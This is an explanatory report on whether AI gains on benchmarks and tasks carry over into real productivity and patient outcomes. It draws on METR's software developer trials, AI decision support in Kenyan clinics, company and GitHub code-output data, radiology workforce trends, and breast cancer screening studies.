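Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took another 4%. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and about 5 minutes of waiting.

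The developers also lost time on code they never used, because they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and solved it by hand. Each suggestion covered only part of a task, so the 44% figure doesn't fit the simple model exactly. As a rough guide, though, an AI that succeeds on 44% of hour-long tasks and needs 5 minutes of prompting for each one saves time only if checking each result takes less than about 21 minutes.

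Developers also had to work on the suggestions they accepted. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Some of the problems arose because the AI lacked information that developers knew but nobody had written down. For example, one developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions of the software.

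An earlier experiment, which Becker and colleagues cite, found that AI made programmers 56% faster. Participants had to write a simple web server that passed a set of automatic tests they could see, so checking took almost no effort. In METR's trial, the work had to satisfy an experienced reviewer, and the only way to check whether it would was to read it. The two experiments also used different tools and participants, so checking may not explain the whole difference, but the results match the model's prediction.

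The trial's results weaken several objections to it. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Developers who used AI as they normally would were also slower, though some others said the experiment had led them to overuse it. Developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, which could mean they did more on each task, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

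The effect of skill is harder to dismiss. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. One person is too few to support a conclusion, but the researchers accept that much more practice might have helped.

The setting is the more serious limit. The slowdown was greater on tasks where developers had more experience, and developers found AI helpful with unfamiliar tools. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Even in this trial, AI may have had benefits that completion times don't measure. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor afterward.

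### The results turn toward a speedup

The 2025 result is out of date because both the models and the way programmers use them have changed. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In a February update, METR (2026) gave separate estimates for the two groups.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
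|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

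### When professionals refuse to work without AI

Trials like METR's need people who agree to do some of their work without AI. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to give up AI for half their tasks, although METR paid them and let them choose the work. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the least likely to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

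Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total time by 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, AI will cut the total time for the remaining six by about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

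A reanalysis of METR's data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain. The developers could apparently predict somewhat where AI would help, so the tasks they held back were probably ones with larger gains. The paper also estimates a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, but the highest of many individual estimates is partly due to luck, as is the best score in a group of doctors.

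Some developers also dropped tasks after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers mostly dropped the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. A different bias could work in the opposite direction. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it, which would make AI look better in a trial.

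The same difficulty will affect other professions as they adopt AI. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Researchers who want a group of lawyers without AI will increasingly have to choose between people who avoid it on principle and people who are out of practice at working without it.

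### Other ways to measure the benefit

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but the 2025 trial is a strong reason to distrust them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

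The gap between speed and value may arise because AI speeds up some work that adds little value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the project may hardly have needed one. The value estimates may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

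METR has also considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. In another approach METR lists, a researcher used 5,305 transcripts of staff members' sessions with an AI coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

The most recent attempt, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, had no group working without AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time for the same task, making an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

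Participants could not hold back their favorite tasks, and nobody had to work by hand. But the pilot covered only one task, and progress on it is unusually easy to check because anyone can run the script and time it. A newer model's advantage could be smaller on work that someone has to read closely. The pilot also compared one AI with another, so it doesn't estimate how much time either model saves a programmer compared with working alone.

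## Why better task performance may not change the final result

AI can do one task better or faster without making much difference to the result that patients, clients or software users care about. The task may be only a small part of the job, or a later step may limit how much work gets finished.

### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose a legal case takes ten hours, including four hours of drafting, and AI makes the drafting four times as fast. The drafting now takes one hour, but the rest of the work still takes six, so the case takes seven hours instead of ten. That is only 1.43 times as fast overall.

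If *f* is the share of the original time that the task took up, and *s* is how many times faster the task has become, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. In the example, *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 4, which gives 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43.

| Share of time the task takes up | Task twice as fast | Task four times as fast | Task takes no time |
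|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

If drafting takes up 40% of the time spent on a job, an AI that drafted instantly would make the whole job only 1.67 times faster. Doubling the speed of a task that takes up 80% of the time has the same effect. Prompting and checking count as part of the task, so they limit how much the AI can speed it up, however quickly it writes. Headline comparisons sometimes report the AI's speed, but they rarely measure the task's share of the job.

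If wrong diagnoses cause 20% of a clinic's bad outcomes, and AI prevents a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, bad outcomes fall by about 5%.

### When a later step can't keep up

The formula describes a job that one person does from start to finish. In an organization, different people often work on different steps at the same time, and the slowest step determines how fast the whole process runs.

Suppose a software team writes 20 code changes a week, and its reviewers have time for 25. If AI doubles the number written to 40, the team finishes 25 a week, a gain of 25%, and another 15 pile up unreviewed each week. Writing changes even faster would add to the pile without increasing the number finished. To finish more, the team would have to find more reviewers, review less carefully or automate the reviewing.

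### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Two studies in the same network of Kenyan clinics examined how AI help affected clinicians' decisions and patients' health. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, uses AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

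*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians to receive the AI tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

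The benefit took effort to achieve. In the first month, clinicians with the tool often left the problems behind its red alerts uncorrected, and any reduction in treatment errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with one another. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them.

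Patients' own reports did not clearly improve. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda's calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because the first group had gotten the medicine they wanted.

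OpenAI funded this study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Independent researchers led the next one.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The clinicians mostly treated common problems such as fevers and infections.

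Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the AI group on each of the three.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

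| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Odds are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, so when failures are this rare, a ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result was not statistically significant.

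### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, yet the adjusted figure suggests that AI prevented some. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The analysis includes 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 with AI and 585 without at Pipeline. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, its unadjusted total would be higher.

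These invented figures for two clinics show how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic with the higher failure rate. An adjusted figure compares patients within the same clinic, so it is the better estimate of the tool's effect.

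Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This figure is an estimate from a statistical model, and it favors AI even though the researchers counted eight more failures in the AI group. The estimates for individual clinics favored AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

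### "No effect shown" and "no effect"

The trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failure, but it also did not show that AI has no effect. That would take a narrow interval around an odds ratio of 1, and the trial's interval is compatible with odds of failure anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher with AI.

The interval is wide because there were only 196 treatment failures among more than 9,000 patients, and chance alone could easily shift the count in either group by ten or more. The group without AI had 94 failures, so the AI group would have needed about 69 or fewer for even a simple comparison to reach statistical significance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is at the very edge of what the results allow.

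A realistic benefit might be much smaller. Suppose clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures, and AI prevents 15% of those errors. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.5. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 260,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and even more if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

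The trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit in these clinics but weak evidence against a modest one, which could still be worthwhile because the AI cost about four cents per patient.

### Why better decisions may not have helped more patients

Many of these patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told NIHR Birmingham BRC that primary care deals largely with common conditions, including many that clear up on their own. Better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating conditions like high blood pressure.

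Clinicians did not always follow the tool's advice, either. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time. As in the trials with written cases, people lost some of the benefit of the AI's accuracy by rejecting good advice.

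Some of the measured improvement may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In both studies, experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans from what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, a typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. In the trial, the specific decisions that the researchers checked hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, clinicians made the right choice about antibiotics 42% of the time with AI and 46% without. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with AI and 5.5% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

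But the tool did seem to affect some prescribing, because spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the group without AI may already have used the tool for weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI gradually triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it. If they kept what they had learned, the trial's two groups would have differed less than if the group without AI had never used the tool.

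### Twice as many code changes at one company

Software is a good field for finding a later step that limits total output, because companies record every stage of the work. In its trials, METR timed developers on individual tasks, but the times excluded the hours other people spent reviewing the code.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happened, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

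The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

Some of the increase may not have been due to AI. Developers were not randomly assigned the tools, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes in colleagues' output over the same months. By this method, AI accounts for a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. The gain was concentrated in newer projects. In projects from before 2022, output rose only about 12% after developers adopted AI, which could be due to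 chance.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

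The company therefore got past the bottleneck, but with much less human checking. It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of reverted changes stayed stable, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers only revert faults they notice, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues also caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity, and their data don't show whether customers got better software.

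### From writing code to releasing software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, followed the work further, to the point where software reaches its users. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table adds together the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

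| What the researchers counted | Level with AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Lines of code are the least informative measure, since AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose.

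If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, the speedup formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. This is only a rough illustration, because the study measured how much developers produced, not how they spent their time.

Demirer and colleagues argue that the remaining human work limited the total. People still have to review changes, fit them together and decide when a program is ready. They also estimated how easily extra code can replace human effort at the next stage, and their "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 means that it hardly can. At zero, each stage would need code and human effort in fixed proportions, and above 1, more code could largely make up for less effort. They fitted the model behind this estimate only to the autocomplete results and describe it as highly stylized, so the estimate is less certain than the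 pattern in the table.

Other explanations are possible. Developers may use AI for experiments they never intend to release. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

Evidence from app stores suggests that weak demand can also limit results after software is released. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. However, the total number of user ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, which suggests that total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new releases did not rise in Google's app store or its browser extension store either.

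The additional apps may be bad, or people may not find them among so many others. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and the data exclude software that companies build for their own use. If the problem is people's limited time and attention for new apps, even perfect code wouldn't solve it.

These limits may matter less as AI takes on later stages of the work. Autocomplete only helped developers write code, and releases rose by 10%. Agents that work alongside developers can do more of the job, and they added another 20% to releases.

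### Radiologists a decade after Hinton's prediction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand.

- The average salary for a radiologist was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.
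- Demand for radiologists has risen by 26% since the prediction, and nearly all of them use AI daily, according to Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. This is an opinion piece, so the figure deserves less weight than official employment statistics would.
- There was still a shortage of radiologists in November 2026, while the number of scans kept growing, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*.

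Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that help with reading by detecting abnormalities, measuring tumors, putting urgent scans first and drafting interpretations. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, perform biopsies and train younger colleagues.

How much more work a radiologist can do with AI that speeds up reading depends on how much of the day they spend reading. Someone who reads scans remotely might spend 80% of their time on it, and someone who mostly performs procedures might spend 20%. If AI doubled their reading speed, the first could do 1.67 times as much work and the second only 1.11 times as much. Screening programs have more to gain than most departments because their work is nearly all reading, and AI has already reduced the reading workload in breast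 screening.

Growing demand can offset even a large gain in productivity. If radiologists spend 40% of their time reading and AI doubles their reading speed, they can do 25% more work. If a hospital's workload also grows by 25%, it will need just as many radiologists as before. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly argues that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves.

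The job market for radiologists is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training them, but we can infer little from it about how well AI reads scans. Hospitals could be short of radiologists even if AI read every image perfectly. AI may also have saved labor despite the shortage, which might be worse without it.

Faster reading also can't help patients who are waiting for someone to take the scan. The San Francisco Bay Area has a shortage of 600 imaging technicians, the people who operate the scanners, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Where technicians are the bottleneck, a hospital could halve the time it takes to read a scan and still scan no more patients.

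## Comparisons that held up in practice

Radiologists have had two generations of software to help them find breast cancer. The first did well in tests but didn't improve accuracy in ordinary use, while the second has so far done much better. Because the task stayed the same, comparing the two may help explain why some test results carry over to practice and others don't.

### The first attempt

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising studies on prepared sets of mammograms.

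In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers undetected at screening, both with and without CAD. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it. They also flagged 23.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 16.9%.

About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 at screening. Among 2,000 screened women, the same changes would find about one more cancer and cause about 140 more false alarms. This estimate is crude because the 31 cancers were unusually hard to see, but it makes the result look much less encouraging.

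CAD spread anyway. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began paying more for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Researchers measured its effect with data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of US registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. The table shows results from two of their studies, published in 2007 and 2015.

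| | 1998–2002, without CAD | 1998–2002, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The 2007 study covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities. Seven facilities adopted CAD, and the table compares their results before and after. Biopsies rose by 20%, and the small rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that CAD led radiologists to call back about 157 women for each extra cancer found, which is close to the rough figure above. NEJM Clinician reports that a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers also found more callbacks and no change in sensitivity.

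The 2015 study covered 625,625 digital mammograms and 271 radiologists. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Radiologists may have overlooked visible cancers that the software did not mark, though the researchers urge caution about this subgroup.

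None of these studies assigned CAD at random, so differences between the women or the facilities could have hidden a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

### Tests of the newer systems

Older CAD looked for features that engineers had specified, while newer systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. The best-known early comparison is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), which Google funded. It tested an AI system on a large British set representative of screened women and on an American set enriched with cancers.

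Compared with the radiologists' original decisions, the system reduced false alarms by 1.2 percentage points and missed cancers by 2.7 points in Britain. In the United States, the reductions were 5.7 and 9.4 points. The system's lead was therefore much smaller on the more realistic British set, though screening also differs between the two countries in other ways.

HealthDay's *AI system outperforms radiologists in breast cancer prediction* reports that, in a separate reader study, the system's area under the curve was 11.5 points higher than the average radiologist's. It also describes a simulation in which the AI took part in Britain's double reading, where two people examine every mammogram. In the simulation, accuracy held up and the second reader's workload fell by 88%.

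Reader studies may generally overstate how well AI systems perform relative to radiologists. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI averaged 0.87 in such studies and radiologists 0.81. But AI and radiologists performed similarly when researchers used the decisions radiologists had originally made about consecutive screened women. This is consistent with the laboratory effect described earlier, in which radiologists did worse in a test than in the clinic.

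In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI working alone and found no sign that enriched sets changed the AI's scores. The scores varied widely for other reasons. The researchers estimate that the area under the curve in a new screening program could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

### Nearly half a million women in Germany

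The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI software, made by Vara, fitted into the usual double reading.

1. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list of work.
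2. The radiologist read every mammogram, including the tagged ones, and made a first decision.
3. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong but the software found the mammogram highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and marked the area.
4. The radiologist decided whether to change the reading.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back similar numbers of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

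The adjustment to these figures matters a lot because radiologists chose for themselves when to use the AI. Some used it for the mammograms tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left fewer cancers in the AI group than random assignment would have. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this and for differences between radiologists. The unadjusted rates per 1,000 women were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers, and 44.5 and 38.4 callbacks.

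The researchers tested their method on an imaginary intervention that should have made no difference, and it estimated almost no effect. This makes the adjusted result more credible, but a study without random assignment can't rule out other differences between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would never become dangerous, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Older CAD also found more ductal carcinoma in situ without clearly finding more invasive cancer, so this part of the German result is a reason for caution.

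### A randomized trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

An interim analysis found 44% fewer readings in the AI group, about what one would expect from the design. Roughly 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

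In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screenings. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
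|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. MASAI's AI group did better than double reading with little more than half the readings. Double reading was a demanding comparison because it catches more cancers than a single reader does. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports rates of 73.9% for double reading and 63.7% for a single reader in a Danish program.

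Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI did not miss many more cancers. ecancer's statement that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12% goes further than that.

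The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because about two thirds of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer appearing between screenings. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

Some of those additional cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may help, but others might never have caused illness. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, follow-up should show fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings. Encouragingly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 versus 59), although this difference could be due to chance.

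Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported screening saves lives. But the rate of interval cancers is a much better guide to whether it does than a test-set score, because these cancers tend to be more advanced and harder to treat than those found at screening.

### What differed the second time

Better software and a better place in the workflow could both have helped patients directly. A realistic test or a better endpoint only helps researchers find out whether a system is useful.

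Older CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it caught, even on an optimistic assumption about how many it caught. In Germany, by contrast, radiologists saw 2,233 safety net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. This improvement reflects the workflow as well as the software, because the German system showed an alert only when the software rated a mammogram highly suspicious and the radiologist had already cleared it.

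A British trial offers some evidence about the effect of workflow alone, because it used the old software in a defined role, as a replacement for the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in 31,057 women. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers found 87.7%. The callback rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%.

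So even the older software could nearly replace a second reader. In the United States, where double reading was less common, CAD mostly gave a single radiologist more marks to consider, which may partly explain why it failed there.

Workflow is probably only part of the explanation, because the newer systems helped radiologists find more cancers than standard double reading did, while CAD in Britain only matched it. The software is the most likely other reason, but the studies took place in different countries and more than a decade apart. To separate the effects of software and workflow, researchers would have to test old and new software in the same workflow. In MASAI, the AI did two jobs for every woman in the AI group, choosing the number of readers and marking suspicious areas, so the results can't show how much each job contributed.

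Improving the software may also have diminishing returns. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the product used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

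The two generations differed in when the evidence arrived. CAD was already in wide use before the large studies reported, whereas MASAI produced randomized results while many screening programs were still deciding what to do. Neither the test population nor the endpoint can explain why the two generations had different effects, because the US studies of CAD also followed ordinary screened women for a year to count missed cancers.

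The Swedish results come from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were fairly experienced. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### How often clinical trials of AI succeed

Mammography could be an exception, so trials of medical AI as a whole are also relevant. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023, of which 70 (81%) met their main endpoint. Two earlier reviews cover different periods and use different definitions.

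- Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 trials published up to July 2021. Results favored the AI tool in 76.9% of them.
- *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* covers 65 trials published from 2010 to 2020. Nearly two fifths showed no benefit over standard care. More than half of these trials tested traditional statistical tools, so the figure says less about current AI.

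Most published trials therefore succeeded, which seems to conflict with the idea that good test results rarely carry over to practice. However, there are several reasons to think the true success rate is lower.

Researchers and journals are less likely to publish failed trials, which could explain a good part of the 81% success rate in Han and colleagues' review, but probably not most of it. The review covered 70 successes and 16 failures. If the true success rate were 60% and every success was published, there would have been about 47 failures, and about two thirds of them would have to be unpublished. That is a lot but not impossible. For the true rate to be 30%, about 90% of the failures would have to be unpublished.

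The trials are also concentrated in a few fields. According to Insight's *Theory to Therapy* (2024), 37 of the 86 were in gastroenterology, where AI is commonly used to point out growths during a colonoscopy. A doctor can check each alert immediately by looking at the spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise finds the strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy and breast screening. But gastroenterology can't account for the whole result, because even if all 37 trials succeeded, 33 of the other 49 (67%) must have succeeded too.

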